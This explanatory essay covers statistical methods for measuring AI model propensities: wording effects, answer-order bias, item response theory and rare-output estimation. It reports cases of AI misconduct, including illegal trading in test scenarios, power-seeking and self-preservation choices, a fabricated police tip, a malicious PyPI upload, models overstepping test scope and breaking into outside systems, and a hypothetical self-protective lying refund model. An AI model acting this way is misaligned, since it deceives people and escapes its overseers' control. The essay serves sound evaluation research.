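More runs of one prompt give a better estimate for that prompt, but they don't show what the model would do if someone phrased the request differently. Libert and colleagues tested this by altering the insider-trading scenario while keeping the decision and its stakes the same. They changed the wording, the formatting, and the names of the AI system, company, manager, traded stock and software tools. They ran each variant 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

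Llama 3.3 70B never traded illegally under some company names and did so in 88.7 per cent of runs under others. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 points for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. With 300 runs, the standard error of a rate is at most 2.9 points, so sampling error cannot explain these gaps. They are also at least as large as the effect of temperature in the same scenario. Across these four models, rewording the prompts had a much stronger effect than changing a single name or the formatting.

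To separate the effect of wording from sampling error, Libert and colleagues subtract the variance that chance alone would produce. If $s^2$ is the variance of the observed rates across wordings, $\bar p$ their average and $n$ the number of runs for each wording, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = s^2 - \frac{\bar p (1-\bar p)}{n}$$

with any negative result counted as zero. Suppose that a researcher tries five wordings, with 100 runs each:

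| Rates for the five wordings | Observed variance | Variance expected from chance | Spread due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 0.0250 | 0.0021 | about 15 points |
| 26%, 28%, 30%, 33%, 33% | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | none detectable |

Both models average 30 per cent, but only the second has a rate that one could quote without naming the wording.

In their main study, Libert and colleagues gave nine models five wordings of each of three new dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording shifted the rate of at least one choice by more than 50 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest shift was 99 points. The researchers consider whether the models have an underlying policy that the wording obscures or have no policy apart from their responses to particular wordings, and the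 data fit both explanations.

These results affect how a researcher should divide a fixed number of runs among wordings. Suppose there are 300 runs for a model whose rate varies by 15 points between wordings, like the first model in the table. If all the runs use one wording, the estimate of the model's average rate across wordings has a standard error of about 15 points. The error falls to about 7 points with five wordings and 4 with thirty. Running each of 300 wordings once would bring it below 3 points, but would not show whether the model breaks the law occasionally under every wording or always under a few.

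Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is if each run is counted as a separate observation. Didenko and colleagues ran each of the 225 scenarios in their benchmark of cultural values at least 30 times. They note that counting every run separately would turn 225 data points into 6,750 and understate the errors by a factor of about 5.5. They found that models mostly kept their rank order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. Claims that one model is more secular than another are therefore safer than claims about how often a model gives the secular answer.

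### Yes, no and the order on the page

Even a yes-or-no question can be misleading. The Huang who measured decisiveness, not the Huang of the airport study, asked models about moral dilemmas using both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Some prompts listed "yes" first and others listed "no" first. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers to the two questions.

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both times. Huang measured this bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where either end is the strongest possible bias. When "yes" was printed first, the bias was −0.91, which combines a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a bias of 0.21 towards whichever option came last. These figures are based on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. If Sonnet had been asked only whether it approved, it would have seemed to object to nearly everything.

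A model that tends to answer "yes" may favour the word itself or favour endorsing what the question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied which label meant approval and which came first. GPT-5.6 Luna had seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −0.08. With the new labels, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing the proposal, regardless of label or position. This bias fell to 0.22 as Huang raised the model's reasoning effort.

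The safest remedy Huang tried was to let models answer in free text and have another model classify the decision in each answer. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The classified decisions also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

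Didenko and colleagues' benchmark may be open to the same problem. They always printed the two options in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could automatically identify the answer that counted towards the score, that answer came second. A model that favoured second options would score high whatever its values. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they did not keep its details.

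### Between too little and too much

These methods all estimate the probability of one behaviour at a time. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to infer a single underlying tendency from a model's answers to many different questions. They adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The usual version assumes that the chance of a right answer always rises with ability. They argue that this assumption is wrong for propensities, because either too much or too little of a tendency can lead to a bad choice.

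One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the 1 per cent chance of $500, and only a model between them chooses the best option. On their scale, reckless models have negative scores and cautious ones have positive scores. A model will probably choose the best option if its risk aversion lies between −3 and 1.

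To get a curve with this shape, they multiply two logistic curves, one rising at the lower edge of the band and the other falling at the upper edge. Let $\theta$ be the model's position on the scale, $b_l$ and $b_u$ the edges of the band, and $r$ half its width. The corrected formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

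Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Huang's model of moral choices, and $a$ sets how sharp the edges are. The correction is necessary because the product of two curves never reaches 1. With $a = 1$, it would peak at 78 per cent for the lottery question and at 39 per cent for a band one unit wide, although a model in the middle of a narrow band should still succeed. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ raises the peak to 1, and the adjusted slope $a'$ keeps the chance near one half at the edges. For the lottery, the formula gives:

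| Model's position θ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best choice | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

If the band has no upper edge, the formula reduces to the standard one for abilities. Researchers place a model on the scale by finding the value of $\theta$ that makes the model's successes and failures most probable.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 easy three-option questions for each, so that failures would reflect tendencies more than lack of skill, and had GPT-4.1 judge the band for each question. They tested twelve models both without instructions and with instructions that pushed them to seven levels from −3 to +3.

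If the measurement works, the measured position should follow the instruction. It mostly did, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity. But instructions about introversion hardly moved the model listed as Nemo (correlation 0.12), and one fit for OpenAI's o1 gave a position of −13.68 with an error of 393, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3. These exceptions may come from the model or from the measurement method.

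The method also gives each model only one number per propensity. A model that is reckless in half its conversations and timid in the rest gets a single position, just as a consistently moderate model does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that two numbers might describe a model better.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities. These include temporal discounting (preferring rewards now to rewards later), need for power, altruism, Machiavellianism and ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence and tradition. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each intended to have a particular band. GPT-5.1 judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. It matched both edges of the intended band exactly in 30.5 per cent of cases, and came within one level on both edges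 in 83.2 per cent.

An error of one level matters on a seven-level scale, because consistently misplaced bands would shift every model's estimated position. Agreement between two models from the same company is also weaker evidence than agreement with people would be. All the intended bands extend to one end of the scale, so each question can detect too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. So far Romero and colleagues have checked only the questions and have not used the battery to place any AI system on its scales.

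### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A measured propensity is useful if it helps predict what a model will do in untested situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using only ratings of the abilities each question required, then adding ratings of the propensities. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

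On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average score by nearly 0.02, from about 0.67 or 0.69 depending on the models' instructions. A second test used six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. When the program had been given other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which chance could explain. When a whole benchmark was held back, the gain was 0.019, and the predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

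These gains are small, though they appear where prediction is hardest. They are also indirect evidence that a model's position carries over from one test to another. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the added ratings describe the questions, and the program learns how those ratings relate to each model's performance from its right and wrong answers. A more direct test would measure a model's caution in one setting and use the result to predict its choices in another.

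A researcher identified only as Tim tried something like this in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The data came from an earlier study that asked models 43,960 questions in which two of 3,302 values conflicted, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Tim ranked the values for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule applied to pairs, and tested the rankings on questions not used to fit them. The rankings predicted the winning value 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

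Tim then checked whether the rankings held in longer conversations, in which an AI auditor tested 20 pairs of values. The check covered only four models, all with rankings that had already predicted well, so it probably overstated the method's accuracy. Each model usually favoured the higher-ranked value in a pair. The rankings were less reliable at predicting which of two models would favour a value more, and worked for only some pairs of models.

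In the final test, which concerned refusals, Tim wrote ten requests that models might or might not refuse, then added details meant to appeal to values that a given model ranked highly. For Grok-4, which valued "academic excellence", a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers included a boast about a calculus exam that the writer expected to ace. The added details generally didn't change whether models refused. The one exception was Grok-4 on extra requests that Claude had written, and Tim thinks this could be chance. Tim suggests that training may have given the models something like firm rules about refusal, which override their other preferences. But the test may have been too weak to show an effect, because a boast about calculus gives a model little reason to disparage women drivers, even if it values academic excellence.

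Didenko and colleagues cite two other studies. One compared the weight that models gave to values with the models' own ratings of matching actions, and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with some negative or indistinguishable from zero. The other found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Until these correlations are stronger, the best way to estimate how often a model will do something in a particular job is to test it in a close copy of that job, under many wordings, and count the times it does so.

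## What does a one-in-a-million response say about a model's values?

Testers can study a model that misbehaves in 3 of every 100 runs by counting its bad responses. If it misbehaves once in a million runs, counting is nearly useless, because a thousand runs of the prompt will almost certainly produce no bad responses. Even a tester who saw one might not know what to conclude from it.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can in principle write anything unless the software truncates the list of candidate tokens. Suppose a confession to murder takes 20 particular tokens, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next. The probability of the confession is then 10⁻⁶⁰. If ten billion people had each sent a billion requests a second since the Big Bang, they would have sent about 4 × 10³⁶, and the confession would almost certainly not have appeared. The model could still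 confess to murder, but the same is true of nearly every behaviour, so we learn nothing about the model from that. Similarly, Manley and Wasserman would not call a concrete block fragile because it would break if it landed on one corner in exactly the right way.

A rate of one in a million is different, because with enough users the behaviour will happen.

### Once a day at a million requests

If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each request, $n$ requests will produce $np$ cases on average. The chance of at least one case is

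$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful reply to one in a million. It averages one harmful reply a day, but some days have two or three and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 per cent. Over a week, the chance is 99.9 per cent.

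Testing before release gives much weaker information than this. If a tester sees no bad replies in $n$ runs, the highest plausible rate of bad replies, $p$, is the one that would produce no bad replies in $n$ runs 5 per cent of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$ for large $n$.

| Clean runs in testing | Highest plausible rate | Bad replies a day this allows, at a million requests |
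|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

When a response never appears in a sample, its true rate may be far below the upper limit the sample implies, but the sample can't show how far. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero does not help distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

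Angell and colleagues measured how much a short test can miss. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 requests that a model ought to refuse, without using any tricks to get around the refusal. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B tied with Llama 3.1 8B at 1.6 per cent under greedy decoding, but reached only 64 per cent with 10,000 samples per request.

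Another model judged which replies were harmful, and with 10,000 replies per request, even its rare errors can matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce harm even if the model being tested never did. But a judge that erred at that rate on every model would have flagged far more than the 17.9 per cent of requests it flagged for Olmo, so false alarms of this kind cannot explain most of Llama's 74 per cent.

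### Two models that lie once in a thousand replies

An overall rate of bad replies does not show which messages lead to them. Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer refund requests, and the model sometimes falsely tells a customer that it has issued a refund. Model A tells this lie with probability 0.001 whatever the customer writes. Model B tells it half the time in response to one message in 500, and never in response to the rest. Since 0.5/500 is 0.001, both models lie in 1 reply out of 1,000.

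Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying in response to any message, while another always lies in response to 1 message in 1,000 and never to the rest. A test that runs 10,000 different messages once each will catch about 10 lies from either model, and the number will vary by chance in the same way for both. To tell the models apart, the tester has to rerun a message that produced a lie.

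| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies expected in 10,000 different messages, one run each | 10 | 10 |
| Lies expected in 20 reruns of a message that produced one | 0.02 | 10 |
| Chance that the 20 reruns produce no lie | 98% | about 1 in a million |
| Chance that a customer who got a lie and asks again gets another | 0.1% | 50% |

Rerunning all 10 messages takes 200 runs, or 2 per cent on top of the original test.

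Model A's lies look like slips. They occur at random, and nothing the customer says makes them more or less likely. A majority vote over three sampled replies would cut Model A's lies to about 3 in a million and leave Model B's as they were. The earlier pair of models, each truthful 97 per cent of the time, differed in the same way.

With Model B, the tester can look at what the bad messages have in common. If they all come from customers who threaten to leave a terrible review, the model has a tendency to lie when the truth would bring a complaint, which is the kind of tendency people have in mind when they doubt someone's honesty. But the messages might share only an unusual product code, which the software breaks into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. The tendency would then be tied to a string of characters, and it would be odd to call it a value. The tester can find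 out which it is by rewording the bad messages to keep the threat and remove the code. This matters because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Model A's errors may not be entirely accidental. If the model were only confusing its records, it should also tell some customers that they have not had a refund when they have. If all its errors help end the conversation pleasantly, something more systematic than confusion is producing them, even at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

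### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Real models probably fall between A and B, with a probability of misbehaving that varies from prompt to prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that variation to forecast what will happen at a scale nobody has tested. Its term "elicitation probability" means the same as behaviour probability, the probability that a particular prompt produces the behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few prompts where it is largest.

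Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, $Q(1000)$ is roughly the value for the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues want to know $Q(100{,}000)$ without testing 100,000 prompts. They turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to work out from a few decades of records how high a flood to expect in a century. It implies that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. They assume that a transformed version of the elicitation probability, $-\log(-\log p)$, follows the pattern named after Emil Gumbel. The forecast is then a straight line:

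$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c + d \log n$$

They fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Here is an invented example with only two measured points:

| Number of prompts | Worst elicitation probability | −log of that probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.61 | measured |
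| 1,000 | 5% | 3.00 | measured |
| 10,000 | 14% | 1.95 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 28% | 1.27 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 44% | 0.82 | forecast |

If the worst of 1,000 test prompts produces the behaviour 5 per cent of the time, the tester should therefore expect a million prompts to include one that produces it nearly half the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself or important information elsewhere. They generated 100,000 system prompts like those a business might write, each giving the model a personality and a job in a field such as sales or medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, multiple-choice questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, the model might have to choose whether to carry out a change that would temporarily shut it down. The elicitation probability was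 the probability that the model would choose the misaligned action under a given system prompt.

Tests of 100 to 1,000 system prompts were used to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The hardest cases were those in which no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the likelier one. The average error there was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. In those cases, forecasts of how many system prompts would make the misaligned answer likelier were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

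In separate experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast misuse, where people try to get forbidden information out of a model. When they used 900 queries to forecast behaviour over 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of these forecasts, and the simpler method did so in 72 per cent.

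These results are more informative about method than about what Claude valued. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and they assumed that deployment prompts would resemble those in the test. Still, the power-seeking experiment is a useful example of a rare behaviour. A few job descriptions out of many thousands could make the power-seeking answer the usual one, although none of the jobs called for seizing power. This is closer to Model B than to Model A, and it raises the possibility that an unusual job description brings out a character with different preferences. The other pattern also appeared in the misuse experiments, where the chance of at least one harmful reply in a large deployment could be high although no single query was likely to produce one.

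### Estimating what nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton studied models that used greedy decoding, so a given input always produced the same next token and all the randomness came from the prompts. They drew inputs at random from eight sources, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often a model would output a particular token. They chose tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true frequencies, they ran three very small models on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. They then tested estimation methods that could run a model only 65,536 times.

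In importance sampling, the older approach, the researcher draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, and weights each sample to correct for the change. Wu and Hilton used it to search for inputs that would trigger the token.

Their alternative can estimate an output's probability without finding an example of it. A weather office that has never recorded a gale during a frost can still estimate how often the two will coincide, if they occur independently. Similarly, one of their methods splits the model's final internal activity into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce a token that never appeared in the real ones.

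Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how each can fail. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input, so its estimate falls to zero. The other approach mostly overestimates, because the two parts of the model's activity that it treats as independent are not truly independent. A tester who used both could easily get an estimate of zero from one and a fairly high probability from the other.

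A one-in-a-billion figure like this is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts people send. Wu and Hilton note that people trying to break a model's safeguards will look for the inputs that are rare now.

Angell and colleagues held the prompt fixed and applied importance sampling to the model's random choice of response. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushed it towards harmful replies. Suppose the original model forges a doctor's note once in 10,000 runs, always in the same words, and the unsafe version does so half the time. In 500 samples of the unsafe version, about 250 are forgeries. Each is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the unsafe version. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's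 rate. Five hundred samples of the original model would have had a 95 per cent chance of containing no forgery.

In the paper's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting did. It requires altering a model's internal activity and reading its token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude Fable 5.2. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers some models that outsiders can only query. It estimates how often ordinary prompts would make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, for ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its worst behaviour become more accurate.

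### Slips, lapses and the length of a life

People also occasionally do things that are unlike them. Someone puts salt in the coffee, calls a daughter by the dog's name, or forgets to pay for a newspaper. Friends do not revise their opinion of the person, partly because of the kind of error it is. Such errors usually resemble what the person meant to do, the person corrects them on noticing, and they do not happen more often when the person stands to gain. Friends would have more reason to revise their opinion of someone who forgets to pay for newspapers but never forgets to collect change.

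We can look for the same features in a model, although its errors develop differently. A sampling slip is a single unlikely token. Suppose the model that usually refuses to forge a note draws "Here" as its first word, against odds of 10,000 to 1. The text now begins like a helpful reply, and the most probable continuation may be the whole note. One unlikely token then leads to several hundred words of competent forgery, which doesn't look like an accident.

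There is some evidence that models have trouble abandoning a course of action once they have started on it. In a cybersecurity exercise that a configuration error had connected to the real internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. For an assessment of this and other incidents, published in September 2026, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder to stay within the task added. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came after it. Unlike a person, who usually stops once they notice a slip, a model can treat its own slip as evidence about what it should do next.

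A model also acts on far more occasions than a person does. Suppose a woman receives 20 requests a day for 50 years, 365,000 in all, and would betray a confidence in response to one request in a million. The chance that she ever does it is about 31 per cent, so most people with her tendency would never betray anyone. A model with the same tendency and a million requests a day would betray someone most days. Everyday judgements of character developed among people whose lives are too short to show such tendencies, so "she would never do that" may be a fair description of a person but false of a model that is equally likely to do it on each request.

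### Does the tail count?

One position is that very rare behaviour is noise and should be left out of an account of a model's values. Training lowers the probability of bad replies but never to zero, and people who say a model values honesty don't mean that it could never lie. For a single user, the remaining probability is negligible. This position is reasonable for Model A, at least if its errors go in both directions. It is a serious mistake for Model B, because a behaviour can be very rare across all messages and still occur half the time in one kind of situation. An account that leaves out the rare behaviour leaves out that situation, which the next company to use the model may face every day.

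Another position is that rare responses belong in the model's profile, weighted by their probability. This fits the idea of values as propensities and seems the most accurate. But on an ordinary scale, rates of one in a million and one in a billion both look like zero, even though a model with the lower rate is a thousand times safer.

Under Luce's rule, the natural logarithm of the odds against an option measures how strongly a model disfavours it, in units of noise. It is 0 for a coin toss, 6.9 for a rate of 1 in 1,000, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. Rare responses are the best evidence of how strong an aversion is, since a test of 100 runs would probably find no lapses at any of the last three rates and so couldn't distinguish them.

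But the scale depends on the rule. Under Thurstone's bell curve, the same rates are 3.1, 4.8 and 6.0 standard deviations from an even split. Going from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million takes as much extra aversion as going from a coin toss to 1 in 1,000 under Luce's rule, but only about half as much under Thurstone's. The two rules gave almost the same answer for the choice between the marsh and the car park, but they differ at these low rates, where data to choose between them are hardest to get. Stray errors also limit how strong an aversion can be measured. If one run in a million goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the options, no aversion can appear stronger than that rate implies.

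The view most opposed to treating rare responses as noise is that they settle whether a model holds a value when the harm is grave. Suppose a model fills orders for a hospital pharmacy and, once in a million orders, deliberately sends a lethal dose. Most people would say that it doesn't value patients' lives, rather than that it values them slightly less than perfectly. Doris similarly thinks that loyalty may require unfailing conduct. The judgment about the pharmacy model rests on the idea that some values rule out an act entirely, so that even considering it is a failure.

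Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, as "always" was for dispositions. The usual fix is to require a rate low enough for the harm in question. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to use a model, but it no longer describes the model's values. A lethal dose caused by a misplaced decimal point would also kill the patient and give the hospital the same reason to switch the system off, but nobody would infer from it that the model was indifferent to life. The imagined case is so damning because the model acts deliberately, and how often a response occurs cannot establish whether it was deliberate.

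A better test is whether the rare behaviour responds to reasons, as the honest model's replies to the manager did and the weighted coin's did not. Suppose the refund model lies once in a million replies when nothing is at stake, once in 10,000 when the truth will bring a complaint, and once in 100 when the customer threatens to have the shop replace it. The one-in-a-million rate is then the low end of the model's regular tendency to protect itself, and it belongs in any description of the model's values. If the rate stays at one in a million throughout, the lie is probably a slip. Counting lies directly would take millions of runs in each condition, so this test is practical mainly for researchers who can use a method like Angell and colleagues' reweighting.

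### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. The police learned of the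 tip in October, when Anthropic told them, and found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic describes most of the actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. The false tip does not fit this description well, since there was no restriction to work around. A model that has to invent a task for a page with a form will naturally fill in the form, and it needs something to write. It may have treated the tip as sample text, as a programmer types "John Smith" into a form to test it. On that reading, the model showed no wish to mislead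 detectives, and its fault was instead failing to consider that a real family and real investigators were involved.

The event shows that Haiku 4.5 has a nonzero probability of doing this, which softmax already guarantees. The probability is also probably not astronomically small, because we would not expect to see an event with a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰. To say more, we would need the number of runs. One event in 100 runs is compatible with rates from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, while one event in a million runs is compatible with rates from 0.025 to 5.6 in a million. Fortune does not report how many pages the model visited.

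Even knowing how many pages the model visited would not be enough to interpret the false tip. Suppose the model visited a million pages and only two had a form for reporting crimes. The false tip would be a one-in-a-million event per page but a one-in-two event per form, as with Model B. If 5,000 pages had such forms, the rate per form would be 1 in 5,000, and a stray draw would be a more natural explanation. A single transcript looks the same in both cases. The tip was also found by someone looking for odd behaviour, so the number of similar events that nobody noticed is unknown too.

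The evidence is much clearer when the number of runs is known. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 35. At that rate, we can conclude without a theory of rare events that the model had a marked tendency to overstep in that set-up.

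Anthropic's search for cases like the PyPI upload shows how much the choice of runs matters. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about 1 run in 69 million. In a simulated exercise that recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. The rate across all transcripts reflects how rarely the situation arose, since most of them gave the models no opportunity to do anything similar. The simulated rates describe what the models tended to do in that situation, although Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

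Reruns can also show that good behaviour seen in a single transcript was unlikely. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model had broken into the systems of outside companies, recognised that one of them was real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. The rate was 0 when the experimenters swapped in a fictional company's name, and 100 per cent when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. The model was therefore unlikely to stop, but its stopping did depend on a good reason, which was that the company was real.

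Anthropic could not tell whether such a model would have stopped eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. If a few runs were inclined to stop and the rest were not, most would have carried on indefinitely. This is the same difference as between Model A and Model B, but within a single conversation. Only longer reruns could show which explanation is right.

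To investigate the Philadelphia tip, an engineer could run Haiku 4.5 on an offline copy of the page a few hundred times and count the false tips. The engineer could then repeat the test with two variations, one in which the form asks for feedback on a restaurant and one in which the page says that detectives read every submission. If the model invented restaurant feedback as readily as sightings, and stopped inventing sightings when the page mentioned detectives, the July tip would look like thoughtless form-filling. If it kept inventing sightings despite the mention of detectives, a low regard for the truth would be the better explanation.
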